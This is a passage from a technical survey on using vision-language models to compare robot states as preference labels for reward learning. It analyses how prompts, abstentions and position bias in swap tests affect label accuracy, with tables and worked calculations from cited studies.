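| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79% | 75% | 79% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 56% | 54% | 68% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 57% | 61% | 67% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 61% | 58% | 58% |

Descriptions helped two of the weaker models a lot and made no difference to Gemini's average accuracy. On individual tasks, though, they raised Gemini's accuracy from 73% to 87% for pushing a ball and lowered it from 82% to 62% for fighting a spider. A description could do harm by omitting a detail that matters, because the second prompt in Wang and colleagues' procedure contains only text and the model can't get the detail from the image.

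Small changes in the prompt's wording can matter as much as the number of steps. In the task of milking a cow, Phi-3.5-Vision was right 58% of the time when it had to choose between the images, but 90% when the prompt asked only whether the second image was more likely to achieve the goal. A researcher who changes the prompt therefore needs to measure accuracy again.

Luu and colleagues gave Gemini the first, middle and last frames of each clip. They judged that one frame shows too little of what the robot is doing, while 30 would make each query much slower. Even with three, 10,000 comparisons took about ten hours. They chose three after preliminary experiments but give no accuracies for other numbers of frames, so the benefit of the extra frames is unclear.

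Showing the models more frames had mixed effects in RoboPulse++. When the models saw a whole stretch of video in order, accuracy rose from 33% to 50% for GPT-5.4 and from 35% to 46% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but fell from 59% to 52% for Qwen 3.6 Plus and from 63% to 36% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This version also required a score from 0 to 100 for every frame instead of a direction, which may have caused the losses. *PROGRESSLM* (2026) tested 14 vision-language models, which struggled to estimate progress from a single observation.

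Some setbacks are hard to recognise from two frames because they undo something that happened earlier. Liu, Shen and colleagues collected such cases and compared two specialised judges on them. Robo-Dopamine, which compares two states, recognised 41% of the setbacks, while RoboMeter, which is given the whole sequence, recognised 90%. The judges were also trained differently, but the gap is large enough to suggest that having the whole sequence helps.

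### Doubts about the right answers

All these figures depend on the reference labels being correct, which is doubtful for the sweeping task because its reward includes points for grasping the cube. In the version Chen and colleagues print, a cube in the gripper on the far side of the table earns 2 points, while a loose cube just short of the hole earns nothing. If a model followed its instruction and chose the loose cube, reference labels based on this reward would mark that choice as an error.

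Wang and colleagues sorted pairs into ten bins by true progress but marked the answers by the simulator's reward. In the sweeping task, the two measures can disagree even when the states are far apart, which may help explain why the trend was less clear there than in the drawer and ball tasks.

The formula for agreement with human experts shows roughly how much errors in the reference can lower a model's score. If the reference is right on 90% of pairs and its errors are independent of the model's, a model that is right on 95% will score 86% (0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10), and a perfect model would score 90%. Chen and colleagues call their own labels "pseudo" ground truth and give no formula for them, so it is hard to say how far below 100% a perfect model would score on their test.

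Sudhakar and colleagues use two rules instead of the simulator's reward to decide which frame is better. Within a successful attempt, the later frame is better. Between a successful and a failed attempt from the same starting position, the successful attempt's frame is better. Both rules sometimes give doubtful answers, because a robot may have to move away from an object to get a better grip, and two attempts look almost identical before they diverge. But these cases can't explain Gemini 3's result. The specially trained Qwen model got only about 6% of the pairs wrong. If it could only guess on the doubtful pairs, it would get half of them wrong, so they can make up at most about one pair in eight.

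Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out another weakness of using time as the reference in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*. Any score that rises with time will match the order of frames in a successful attempt, whether or not it reflects the task. They built a benchmark from 1,117 videos of real robots that includes motion with no effect, objects taken to the wrong place, and successes that the robot later undoes. The 27 judges they tested gave scores that tracked how much of the attempt had elapsed more closely than the state of the task. Similarly, Sudhakar and colleagues found that a model trained only on successful attempts, where later is always better, was 26% less accurate at telling successes from failures.

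Human labels avoid some of these faults, but they can rest on information the model never receives. The annotators of RoboPulse++ watched each recording in full and marked whole stretches as progress or setback. Every pair of frames within a stretch gets the same label, even if the robot barely moved between them. Ji and colleagues removed ambiguous stretches from the original RoboPulse. This makes the labels more trustworthy, but it also makes the pairs easier to judge than pairs drawn at random from an agent's memory, where ambiguous pairs are common.

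The images can also lack the information needed for a correct judgment. If the gripper blocks the drawer's edge, the simulator's state still records which drawer is further open, but the images don't show it. The model's best reply would be that it can't tell from the images. Liang and colleagues included videos in which the decisive view was missing, and none of the 27 judges pointed this out.

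## When the model declines to choose

Most prompts let the model answer "no preference" or something similar instead of choosing a state. Klissarov and colleagues say that allowing this reduces mistaken labels and helps to normalise the learned reward. But "no preference" can mean several things, and the way a program handles it depends on a guess about which one applies.

### What "no preference" can mean

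If the model declines to choose between two pictures of the same closed drawer, the states are equal and should get the same score. If it declines because it can't tell which of two different drawers is further open, one may still deserve a higher score, but we can't tell which from the reply. The goal also doesn't rank some pairs, as in the earlier example of a firm grip on the door against a wider opening. No score is right for such a pair until someone makes the goal more precise.

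Wang and colleagues use a single label, -1, for several different cases. They formally define it as meaning that the states are "incomparable or equally preferable", mention "no discernible differences" when describing the method, and prompt the model to answer -1 if its earlier description "is unsure or there is no difference". Chen and colleagues combine the meanings in the same way. Zheng and colleagues define their third label more narrowly, as a judgment that the two observations are equivalent. Müller and Kudenko also offer only "no difference" as a third answer, so a model that is unsure has to pick a picture anyway or report no difference without having judged the two equal.

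Pairs that can't be ranked are common when a task has several goals. *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control* (Zhao, Cahill and Dusparic, 2026) used GPT-4.1-nano to compare text descriptions of a simulated road junction, where the traffic lights should let many cars through but keep carbon emissions low. Being unable to rank two states is different from judging them equal. Suppose that in five seconds one setting lets four cars through and emits 380 grams of carbon, while another lets three through and emits 300 grams. If the two were exactly equal, cutting the first one's emissions by a single gram would make it better. But someone who couldn't rank the original pair probably couldn't rank the new one either.

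Zhao and colleagues expect conflicts like this to produce more ties and less consistent labels. They therefore instruct the model to assess each objective separately, and they state the desired trade-off in the prompt, for example to improve the environmental impact "while preserving or only marginally reducing throughput". This rules out some answers, but GPT-4.1-nano must still judge whether losing one car in four is a marginal reduction.

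Even a model's explanation may not show whether it declined to choose because the states seemed equal or because it was unsure. Klissarov and colleagues report a case in which Llama 2 compared an empty NetHack message with "It's solid stone." and chose neither. It wrote that neither message gave any information about progress, which suggests a tie, and then that it was "difficult to determine" which was better, which suggests doubt. Abstaining was sensible, even though Llama 2 had misread the second message. NetHack prints it when the player bumps into a wall, but Llama 2 interpreted it as meaning that the hero was standing on a stone floor.

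### One pair, three treatments

In the earlier example, the reward model scores a half-open drawer 1.2 and a closed one 0.4, so it predicts a 69% chance that the VLM will prefer the half-open drawer. This time the VLM answers "no preference".

Wang and colleagues discard the pair, as do Venkataraman and colleagues in their work with recorded data, so it doesn't change the reward model's scores. This is the natural choice if the VLM couldn't determine which state was better, because its answer then contains no information about their order. But if the two states were equal, the reward model doesn't learn that from the pair.

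Klissarov and colleagues keep the pair and treat it as half a vote for each state:

loss = −½ ln P(A preferred to B) − ½ ln P(B preferred to A)

For the two drawers, the loss is ½ × 0.37 + ½ × 1.17 = 0.77. The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the two scores are equal, so training pulls them together. The pull is weak when the scores are close and grows with the gap.

Chen and colleagues' progress network takes two pictures and estimates whether the first is better. They convert every "no preference" into the label "the first picture is better", which in effect means that the second shows no improvement. An abstention therefore becomes a correct label if the half-open drawer comes first and a wrong one if it comes second.

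The table shows all three treatments for the two drawers, assuming for simplicity that the progress network starts from the same 69% prediction. The slope is the size of the push on the gap between the scores.

| Treatment of "no preference" | Loss | Effect on the preference for the half-open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Discard the pair | None | None |
| Half a vote for each | 0.77 | Weakens it (slope 0.19) |
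| "No improvement", half-open drawer first | 0.37 | Strengthens it (slope 0.31) |
| "No improvement", half-open drawer second | 1.17 | Weakens it (slope 0.69) |

The last treatment makes sense together with the rest of the method, although it looks like a mistake on its own. If the VLM abstains on a pair in both orders, the network learns to favour whichever picture comes first. Such pairs fail the method's check in both orders, so they earn the agent no progress reward. The method therefore treats an abstention as no progress, which is right for a real tie but also removes the reward for any progress that the VLM can't detect.

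An ordinary reward model gives each picture one score, so the pushes from the two orders would partly cancel. The average push would be (0.69 − 0.31) / 2 = 0.19 towards a smaller gap between the scores, the same as if each picture got half a vote. Labelling abstentions as "no improvement" would therefore have the same average effect as the half-and-half loss, but with more noise.

### When each treatment fits

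The treatment of abstentions also changes the gap between the two states' scores. Suppose that on many pairs like the two drawers, the VLM picks the half-open drawer 60% of the time, picks the closed one 10% of the time and abstains on the other 30%. If the program discards the abstentions, the remaining votes are 6 to 1, and the best-fitting probability for the half-open drawer is 86%. If it counts each abstention as half a vote for each state, the probability is 60% + 15% = 75%. Both treatments rank the drawers correctly, but the gap in scores is 1.8 when abstentions are discarded and 1.1 when they are split.

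This may be what Klissarov and colleagues mean by normalising the reward. If a model never contradicts itself and the program discards its abstentions, the labels don't limit the gap between two states' scores, and training keeps widening it unless the scores have a fixed range. A few votes split evenly between the two states are enough to keep the gap finite.

Some of the half-and-half votes have no effect on training, however. When the two messages in a pair were identical (about 5% to 10% of cases), the program recorded "no preference" without querying Llama 2. The reward model takes only the message as input, so it always gives both the same score, and no change to its parameters can reduce the loss on that pair.

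Tu and colleagues compared the two main treatments. They found that keeping the pairs that failed their double check, with half a vote for each attempt, harmed the reward model, especially early in training, so they discarded those pairs. They give no figures for the difference.

This result doesn't necessarily contradict the choice made for NetHack. Many NetHack messages contain no information about progress, so a tie between two of them is often real. In the robot tasks, the simulator's reward nearly always ranks one attempt above the other, and GPT-4o-mini couldn't identify which. Giving both the same score would then train the reward model on a false tie. A prompt with separate replies for "these are equally good" and "I can't tell" would let a program record the first as a half-and-half vote and discard the second, though this would depend on whether the model can distinguish the two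 cases.

Luu and colleagues gave Wang and colleagues' method a loss that is less sensitive to wrong labels, and it helped only slightly. They suggest that the method's weaker results come more from pairs without a clear answer than from noisy labels. That is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. A loss of this kind works best against scattered errors, so consistent misreadings would explain the result just as well. The method's prompt already allows the VLM to abstain. If ambiguous pairs are the cause, either the VLM is choosing when it shouldn't, or it is abstaining so often that too few labels remain.

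### How often models abstain

Müller and Kudenko count the abstentions of their two small models in the 10,000 comparisons they ran for each task.

| Task | Model | "No preference" answers | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing a button | Ovis2 | 0 | 59.4% |
| Opening a window | Ovis2 | 0 | 54.7% |
| Opening a door | Ovis2 | 26 | 48.5% |
| Opening a drawer | Ovis2 | 98 | 47.7% |
| Turning on a burner | Qwen3-VL | 563 | 70.2% |
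| Opening a microwave | Qwen3-VL | 613 | 75.3% |
| Flipping a light switch | Qwen3-VL | 707 | 60.4% |

For each task, 100 of the comparisons showed two identical pictures, so "no preference" was the only correct answer. On the button and window tasks, Ovis2 chose a picture every time. It also never abstained on frames one step apart in the same attempt, which must account for another 196 comparisons. A choice by Ovis2 on these tasks is therefore no evidence that it detected a difference.

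Qwen3-VL abstained more often than the ground truth justifies. Even if it abstained on all 100 identical pairs, 82% to 86% of its abstentions were on pairs that the ground truth ranks. Some of these abstentions may be sensible, since the ground truth separates states by differences in distance that could be invisible in a picture.

Others may come from the prompt, which differed between the two models. For the kitchen tasks, Qwen3-VL had instructions to answer "no difference" if the gripper was "not visible in either image". Müller and Kudenko probably meant this for pairs where the object hasn't moved and only the gripper's position could show which state is better. But a model that took it literally would call an open microwave and a closed one equal whenever the gripper was out of view. The scenes also differed, so these figures don't show that Qwen3-VL is generally more cautious than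 Ovis2.

Müller and Kudenko report that, within each model, tasks with fewer abstentions had higher accuracy, and they suggest using the abstention rate as a sign of label quality. This would be useful because abstentions can be counted without knowing the right answers. The Ovis2 figures follow the pattern, but with only four tasks, two of them tied at zero, that would happen by chance one time in twelve. The Qwen3-VL figures fit only loosely, since the model's most accurate task, the microwave, had more abstentions than the burner.

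The relationship is reversed when the two models are compared. Qwen3-VL abstained far more than Ovis2, and its lowest accuracy on any task was higher than Ovis2's highest. Müller and Kudenko warn that the pattern may be specific to their models, environments and prompts. At most, a rise in abstentions might be a useful warning when the model and prompt stay the same. An abstention rate of zero does not mean the labels are accurate, since Ovis2 never abstained on the window task and was right on only 55% of pairs.

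Klissarov and colleagues report that Llama 2 gave a usable response about 90% of the time on NetHack. This figure doesn't show how often the model abstained, because a clear answer of "None" counted as a response. The program dropped the remaining pairs because it couldn't read an answer in the replies, even after asking again.

### How scoring can hide abstentions

Counting Qwen3-VL's abstentions as errors would lower its accuracy by 4 to 5 points on each task. For a model that abstains more often, accuracy can depend more on how abstentions are scored than on how well the model judges.

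Chen and colleagues count an abstention as a "no" to whether the second picture is better, so on their balanced test any constant answer scores exactly 50%. If a model's abstentions fall equally on both halves of the test, the rule gives it half a point for each:

score = share of right choices + ½ × share of abstentions

The table compares this rule with two others for five imaginary models on 100 pairs that each have a better picture.

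| Behaviour | Abstentions excluded | Abstentions count as errors | Rule of Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always abstains | No score | 0% | 50% |
| Always picks the first picture | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Guesses | About 50% | About 50% | About 50% |
| Abstains on 40 pairs, right on 54 of the other 60 | 90% | 54% | 74% |
| Always chooses, right on 74 | 74% | 74% | 74% |

This rule does not distinguish between the last two models, although the cautious one makes 6 errors and the other makes 26. A program that discards abstentions would get much cleaner labels from the cautious model. The rule also does not distinguish a model that always abstains from one that always picks the first picture, although the former would supply no labels and the latter a full set of worthless ones.

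This leaves some of the published results hard to interpret. GPT-4.1-nano scored exactly 50% on the sweeping task both when it had to choose immediately and when it could answer freely first. After describing both pictures, it scored 81%. Perhaps it answered "unsure" until the longer prompt helped it choose. Or it may have made the same choice every time. The accuracy figures can't distinguish these explanations, but a count of each answer would.

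Counting abstentions as errors has the opposite problem, since it can make a model look worse than guessing. A similar rule probably had this effect on GPT-5.4's results on RoboPulse++.

### Coverage against accuracy

A model's coverage is the share of pairs on which it makes a choice. A model can usually raise its accuracy by lowering its coverage, since it tends to abstain on the pairs it finds hardest. Suppose the model in the earlier example, which is right on 95% of distant pairs and 60% of close ones, compares 400 distant pairs and 600 close ones. If it abstains on the harder half of the close pairs and is right on 65% of the rest, its coverage falls from 100% to 70% and its overall accuracy rises from 74% to about 82%.

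| When it abstains | Coverage | Right labels | Wrong labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 100% | 740 | 260 | 74% |
| On half of the close pairs | 70% | 575 | 125 | 82% |
| On all close pairs | 40% | 380 | 20 | 95% |

The model's ability to tell states apart is the same in every row. Accuracy rises by 21 points only because the scored pairs get easier, so an accuracy figure that excludes abstentions means little without the coverage, the share of pairs on which the model made a choice.

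The double check of Tu and colleagues also discards some labels to make the rest more accurate. On the button task it raised accuracy from 58.2% to 64.8%. If it discarded about 36% of the pairs, the middle of the range they report, then it removed roughly 19 wrong labels and 17 right ones from every 100 pairs. In that case the discarded labels were about as accurate as coin tosses, so removing them lost little information, though the queries used to produce them were wasted.

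Losing the close pairs in the imaginary example seems almost as cheap. A label that is right with probability p carries

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information about which state is better, assuming either is equally likely to be. This comes to 0.71 bits at 95% and only 0.03 at 60%. All 600 close labels together contain about 17 bits, against 285 for the 400 distant ones. But those 17 bits are everything the labels contain about small differences, and small differences are most of what an agent meets from one step to the next.

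Suppose the VLM abstains whenever two drawers differ by less than half of the full opening, and the program discards those pairs. Every remaining pair has one drawer that is less than half open and one that is more than half open. A reward model could then give −1 to every drawer in the lower half and +1 to every drawer in the upper half. It would rank all the labelled pairs correctly, with the widest gap that Wang and colleagues' score limits allow, so no other scores could fit the labels better. But if an agent pulled the drawer from closed to 40% open, its reward would not change. A real network would soften the jump between the two halves because it tends to give similar pictures similar scores, but the labels don't require this.

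Recording abstentions as half-and-half votes works better here. The comparison is between the jump and a score that rises steadily from −1 for a closed drawer to +1 for an open one, with every degree of opening equally common. When the program discards abstentions, the average loss is 0.13 for the jump and 0.24 for the steady rise, so training favours the jump. When it keeps them as half-and-half votes, the average loss over all pairs is 0.66 for the jump and 0.60 for the steady rise, so training favours the steady rise. An abstention on drawers that are 45% and 55% open now raises the loss if their scores are far apart.

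An abstention can be informative even when the VLM only means that it can't tell, if it mostly abstains on states that really are close. Wang and colleagues' accuracy checks suggest that it often does. Abstentions are misleading when something hides a large difference between the states, such as a gripper in front of an open drawer, because they then bring two scores closer that should be far apart.

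Discarding undecided pairs can also interfere with methods that select the most useful pairs to label. Zhao and colleagues train three reward models at once. Every 5,000 steps, their program draws 5,120 random pairs and sends GPT-4.1-nano the 1,024 on which the three disagree most. Labels for these pairs should improve the reward models most, but the pairs may also be the hardest for GPT-4.1-nano to judge. If it abstains, the program drops the pair and the disagreement remains, so similar pairs are likely to be selected again in the next round.

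## When the answer depends on which state is shown first

A model that never abstains may still have no preference between two states. On the button and window tasks, Ovis2 always chose a picture, but it chose the second far more often than the first. If it would have chosen the second picture whatever that picture showed, the label records only the order in which the program presented the pair.

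### The swap test

The usual check is to ask about each pair twice and swap the pictures the second time. If the model's preferred state changes with the order, one of its two labels is right and the other is wrong. For a model that always chooses, this means that

accuracy over both orders = ½ + ½ × (share of pairs right in both orders − share wrong in both orders)

An accuracy of 60%, averaged over both orders, can describe very different models. One might be right in both orders on 20% of pairs and choose by position on the rest. Another might ignore position and be right on 60% of pairs. *Becoming Experienced Judges* (2025), which tests models that compare written answers to questions about images, reports pair accuracy, which counts a pair as correct only if the model is right in both orders. By that measure, the first model would score 20% and the second 60%.

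Some answers change after a swap because of randomness rather than position. *Order Matters* (Ianaro, Gabbrielli and colleagues, 2026) calls a judge position-invariant if it is as likely to pick a given item when that item comes first as when it comes second. A judge that picks at random meets this definition, but it picks the same item in both orders only half the time. Many language models also answer partly at random. Müller and Kudenko ran Qwen3-VL at a temperature of 0.7, which lets the answer vary between identical queries, so some answers would have changed even without a swap. Repeating each query in the same order would show how often this happens.

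### Ovis2 and Qwen3-VL in both orders

Müller and Kudenko's 10,000 comparisons per task include 4,950 pairs of different pictures, each shown in both orders. The pictures came from only two to four expert attempts per task, so the answers are far from independent.

| Task | Model | Chose first | Chose second | Accuracy when the better picture is first | Accuracy when it is second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
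| Pressing a button | Ovis2 | 1,906 | 8,094 | 29% | 91% |
| Opening a window | Ovis2 | 639 | 9,361 | 12% | 99% |
| Opening a door | Ovis2 | 1,117 | 8,857 | 10% | 88% |
| Opening a drawer | Ovis2 | 567 | 9,335 | 3% | 92% |
| Opening a microwave | Qwen3-VL | 5,436 | 3,951 | 79% | 64% |
| Turning on a burner | Qwen3-VL | 5,356 | 4,081 | 73% | 60% |
| Flipping a light switch | Qwen3-VL | 3,703 | 5,590 | 47% | 66% |

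Müller and Kudenko report the counts but not the last two columns, which are calculated from the counts and the overall accuracies. The calculated values are accurate to within about 1 percentage point for Ovis2 and 4 percentage points for Qwen3-VL, whose abstentions count as errors in these columns.

The button task shows how the calculation works. Ovis2's accuracy was 59.4%, or 5,940 right answers. Let x be the number of times it was right to choose the first picture and y the number of times it was wrong to. Setting aside the 100 comparisons of a picture with itself, which hardly affect the result,

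x + y = 1,906 and x + (4,950 − y) = 5,940

so x is 1,448 and y is 458. Ovis2 found the better picture in 1,448 of 4,950 cases when it came first (29%) and in 4,492 of 4,950 when it came second (91%).

The same counts limit how consistent Ovis2 could have been. If it prefers the same state in both orders, it chooses the first picture exactly once, because that state comes first in only one of the orders. Ovis2 chose the first picture 1,906 times, so it was consistent on at most 1,906 of the 4,950 pairs. It therefore changed its preferred state on at least 3,044 pairs, or 61.5%.

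The model was much more accurate on the consistent pairs than on the rest. By the accuracy formula, it judged 5,940 − 4,950 = 990 more pairs right in both orders than wrong in both. If 1,906 pairs were consistent, it was right on 1,448 of them, or 76%. If fewer were consistent, the share would be higher. The 59.4% accuracy therefore combines fairly good judgments on a minority of pairs with a tendency to choose the second picture on the others.

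The contrast is even greater for the window. Ovis2's accuracy was 54.7%, close to chance, and its answer changed with the order for at least 87% of the pairs. Of the pairs where its answer stayed the same, it judged at least 91% correctly.

On the drawer task, at most about 39% of Ovis2's consistent answers were right, so when it chose the same state in both orders, it usually chose the more closed drawer. Müller and Kudenko suggest that the bright green drawer may look unlike anything in the model's training data.

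Qwen3-VL's lean was weaker, and its direction depended on the object. It chose the first picture in 58% of its choices for the microwave and 57% for the burner, but the second in 60% for the light switch. Its answers may still have been unstable, because pairs where it chose the first picture in both orders cancel out pairs where it chose the second in both. The microwave figures imply that it was right in both orders on at least 43% of the pairs, but it could have been consistent on as many as 80%. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found a similar pattern in models that grade text. GPT-OSS-120B had the weakest lean of the judges tested, but order effects still changed its top choice on 21% to 38% of prompts.

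### Swap tests on recordings of robots

In *EgoTSR++*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the largest swap test on robot states. They took pairs of frames from successful attempts by real robots, counted the later frame as better, and showed each pair in both orders. The table covers the pairs furthest apart in time, and each figure is a simple average over three groups of tasks.

| Model | Accuracy when the better frame is first | Accuracy when it is second |
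|---|---|---|
| InternVL-8B | 2% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 11% | 89% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 36% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 54% | 63% |
| o3 | 68% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 83% | 18% |

InternVL-8B almost always chose the second frame, so its labels contain almost no information about the robot. The larger commercial models were less biased toward one position. Order barely affected the accuracy of o3, a 2025 reasoning model, but o3 was still wrong on about 30% of pairs. The two Qwen2.5 models favored opposite positions, so the bias measured in one model does not reliably predict the bias in another, even within the same family.

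Newer models can have the same problem. Qwen3.5, from February 2026, scored 92% on closer pairs when the better frame came second and 16% when it came first. None of these tests includes the strongest models of late 2026.

The effect of order also varies with the pairs being judged. *AesRM* (2026) tested UniRM, a general model for judging pairs of generated images or videos, and found that swapping the order changed its preference on 30% of the pairs in one benchmark and 10% in another. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which supplied the labels for Chen and colleagues' Minecraft agents, showed only a mild bias toward the left image when it judged edited images. *EditReward* (2025) reports that its accuracy was 55% when the better image was on the left and 50% when it was on the right. Whether it has the same bias on Minecraft images is unknown.

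### What the reward model learns from a biased judge

The effect on training depends on how the program orders the pictures. Müller and Kudenko sample both pictures at random, so the better one is equally likely to come first or second. If the VLM's choice then depends only on position, its label is right half the time.

When the VLM's answer depends on which state is shown first, its labels have the same effect on average as abstentions recorded as half a vote for each state. They pull the reward model's scores for the two states together, even though the VLM did not report having no preference. But if the VLM is queried only once per pair, each of these labels is a random vote for one of the states, which adds noise.

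On the button task, 60% of Ovis2's labels for pairs of different pictures were right. If all the pairs were alike, the best-fitting reward gap between the better and the worse state would be ln(0.60 / 0.40) = 0.41. Labels that were right 76% of the time would give a gap of 1.15. When the states are shown in random order, position bias therefore preserves their ranking but makes the reward gap much smaller, so the reward model needs more labels to learn the ranking.

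Müller and Kudenko also describe this pull towards zero. They consider it harmless for VLM-PBRS because the order of the extra rewards matters more than their size. The pull doesn't change the best policy, but it flattens the potential, so the agent gets a smaller extra reward for each useful step.

They also tried the mean absolute error, a loss that is less sensitive to wrong labels, and found no benefit. The reason may be that such a loss relies on the right labels outnumbering the wrong ones, and neither are in the majority when the VLM's choice follows position.

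A fixed order harms the labels more. A designer might naturally show the VLM the earlier frame first and the later one second, as "before" and "after". With Ovis2's rates on the button task, the labels would be right on 91% of the pairs in which the robot made progress, but on only 29% of those in which it moved away from the goal. The rest would record the setback as progress.

If an untrained agent moves towards and away from the goal equally often, about 81% of the labels would favour the later frame. The reward model receives one frame at a time, without its timestamp, but it can learn what late frames tend to look like. If the arm usually drifts to the left during an attempt, the reward model would give higher scores to an arm on the left, and the agent would learn to move it there.

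A fixed order can also make a judge look more accurate than it is. Ovis2 would have scored about 91% on the button task if it had been shown only successful attempts in time order, but its accuracy over both orders was 60%. A bias towards the second frame may also partly explain why the general-purpose models tested on RoboPulse++ recognised progress so much more often than setbacks.

A network that takes two images as input can learn the position bias directly, so Chen and colleagues run theirs on each pair in both orders. Yang and colleagues measured this effect by training a VLM to compare frames under four ordering rules.

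| Order of the training pairs | Accuracy when the better frame is first | Accuracy when it is second |
|---|---|---|
| Better frame always second | 60% | 84% |
| Better frame always first | 81% | 62% |
| Random | 75% | 79% |
| Every pair in both orders | 78% | 84% |

Models trained on either fixed order did much better in that order. Randomizing the order removed most of the gap in accuracy between the two orders. Showing every pair in both orders gave the highest average accuracy but left a slightly larger gap than randomizing did.

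### Why a model might favour one position

One possible cause is that the model treats the two images as earlier and later moments in a video. Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models Are In-Context Value Learners*, found evidence of this in a method called Generative Value Learning. They gave Gemini 1.5 Pro the frames of a robot video and asked what percentage of the task was complete in each one. When the frames were in time order, the estimates tended to rise steadily, even for failed attempts.

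The researchers then shuffled every frame except the first, which stayed in place to show where the video began, because many robot videos look just as plausible when played backwards. With the frames shuffled, Gemini had to judge progress from what each frame showed. On six simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, its estimates followed the true order of the frames much better in successful attempts than in failed ones. Without shuffling, they followed it almost equally well in both.

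Ma, Hejna and colleagues suggest that models pick up this habit from training on videos whose frames are always in order. If so, a model might treat the second of two pictures as "after", and therefore better, whatever it shows. This would fit the behavior of Ovis2 and InternVL-8B, but it is a conjecture, because the experiment used whole videos rather than pairs and didn't test where the habit comes from.

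The habit can't explain every case, because Qwen2.5-VL-3B favoured the first frame and position bias also appears in comparisons with no time order. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), three sizes of Google's PaLM 2 compared each pair of written summaries in both orders. The largest model chose the same position both times on 18% of the pairs, and the smallest did so on 56%. On those pairs, the largest nearly always chose the first summary, while the smallest nearly always chose the second.

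Another explanation is that most of these models process each part of the input using what came before it but not what comes after. The model can therefore use the first image when processing the second, but not the reverse. Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Identifying and Mitigating Position Bias of Multi-image Vision-Language Models*. When they either let every image draw on every other or cut the links between images, accuracy became more even across positions but fell overall.

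Their results show that order also matters for non-robot images. They used questions whose answers don't depend on the order of the images, such as how many dogs appear in total. Close to 30% of the answers from most of the open models changed between the best and worst orderings, as did about 25% of GPT-4o's. The open models did better on later images, while GPT-4o did best on the first and last.

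But a model that understands the second picture better won't necessarily prefer it. If it sees a closed drawer more clearly in second place, it should reject it more confidently. So it is still a guess that uneven processing explains Ovis2's choices. Ianaro and colleagues also attribute the bias they found to the models' architecture, but the judges in their study, which compared sequences of cooking pictures, favoured the first option by up to 15%, and fine-tuning did not remove this bias.

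The lean toward the second image might come from the answer format. Müller and Kudenko's prompt always lists 0 for the first image, then 1 for the second. A model that favors the digit 1, or the option listed second, would produce the same counts as one that favors the second image. *Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias* (2026) found that LLaVA models did consistently better when the correct answer came first in a list of options, while Qwen models showed little of this bias. Reversing the code so that 0 meant the second image would help distinguish between these explanations for Ovis2.

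### What the remedies cost

Randomizing which state is shown first requires no extra model calls and prevents the worst outcome, in which the reward model learns to prefer late frames. In text grading, *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* found that random shuffling was enough if the only aim was better correlation between scores. But shuffling doesn't make any single label more accurate, because the label is still effectively random when the judge chooses by position.

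Tu and colleagues' double check asks about each pair twice, once in each order, and keeps only the answers that agree. This removes labels that depend on which state is shown first, but it doubles the number of queries per pair and may leave few labels. Müller and Kudenko didn't try it, but their counts give a rough estimate of how it would have affected Ovis2's labels.

| Task | Share right in random order (about 100 labels from 100 queries) | Labels left if only agreements are kept | Share of those right |
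|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a window | 55% | 5 or 6 | At least 91% |
| Pressing a button | 60% | 10 to 19 | At least 76% |
| Opening a door | 49% | At most 11 | At most 46% |
| Opening a drawer | 48% | At most 6 | At most 39% |

For the window and the button, the few labels that remain contain more information than the full set. Measured the same way as for abstentions, 100 random-order labels for the window contain 0.8 bits in total, while the five or six agreements contain at least 3.6. For the button, the figures are 2.9 and at least 3.9. The extra queries would therefore be worthwhile, provided the reward model received enough pairs to learn from so few labels.

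For the door and the drawer, keeping only the answers that stay the same when the states are swapped would make the labels less accurate. This check would remove the answers that change with the order, which are right about half the time when the order is random, and leave a small set of labels that are wrong more often than right. Before adding the check, a designer would need to know that the consistent answers are mostly right.

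Averaging the two orders also takes two queries but discards nothing. *HRLAIF* (2024), which trains a text model on AI preferences, has the judge score both responses in each order and ranks them by their average scores. Probabilities can be averaged the same way. Suppose a VLM compares pictures of a half-open drawer and a closed one, and gives the half-open drawer a probability of 90% when it comes second and 30% when it comes first. The VLM chooses the second picture both times, so a double check would discard the pair. Averaging keeps the pair and gives the half-open drawer 60%, a weak preference.

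If the VLM replies only with 0 or 1, averaging its answers from both orders can't recover that preference, because every pair whose answer changes with the order becomes a tie. On the window task, that would be at least 87% of the pairs, presumably including some that compare a closed window with a fully open one. Recording those as ties would make the scores of different states more similar, and Tu and colleagues found that keeping such pairs as ties harmed their reward model.

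Another option would be to query each pair only once and give more weight to the model's rarer answer. On the button task, Ovis2 usually chose the second picture and was right about 56% of the time when it did, compared with about 76% when it chose the first. Weighting the labels by these accuracies would yield about 4.8 bits per 100 queries, more than the unweighted labels. None of the methods described so far does this. The weights would have to come from pairs with known answers, because on the drawer task the rarer answer was usually wrong.

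Other remedies change the model. Tian and colleagues blend the usual one-way attention between images with two-way attention, without retraining. On one benchmark, this cut the share of answers that changed between the best and worst orderings from 42% to 12% for Idefics2, an open model. Average accuracy across models and benchmarks rose by 2 to 3 points. The method needs access to the model's internals, so it doesn't work on models available only through a company's servers.

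Training on comparisons can reduce the effect of order further. *A Progressive Training Strategy for Embodied Vision-Language Models to Mitigate Spatio-Temporal Hallucinations* (Yang and Yang, 2026) reduced the gap between the two orders from over 70 points to 6.5. In *EgoTSR++*, Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on pairs of frames from robot and human videos. The training data included each pair in both orders, and a list of the task's steps for the more distant pairs. The model's accuracy on the more distant pairs was 92% whichever frame came first.

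The model was trained only on successful attempts. On recordings with failures and recoveries, its accuracy was 64%, and the gap between the two orders was 13.5 points. Adding failed attempts to the training data raised accuracy to 76% and halved the gap. An agent that is still learning fails most of the time, so a judge trained only on successes may be least reliable on the most common pairs.

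## What wrong labels do to the agent that learns from them

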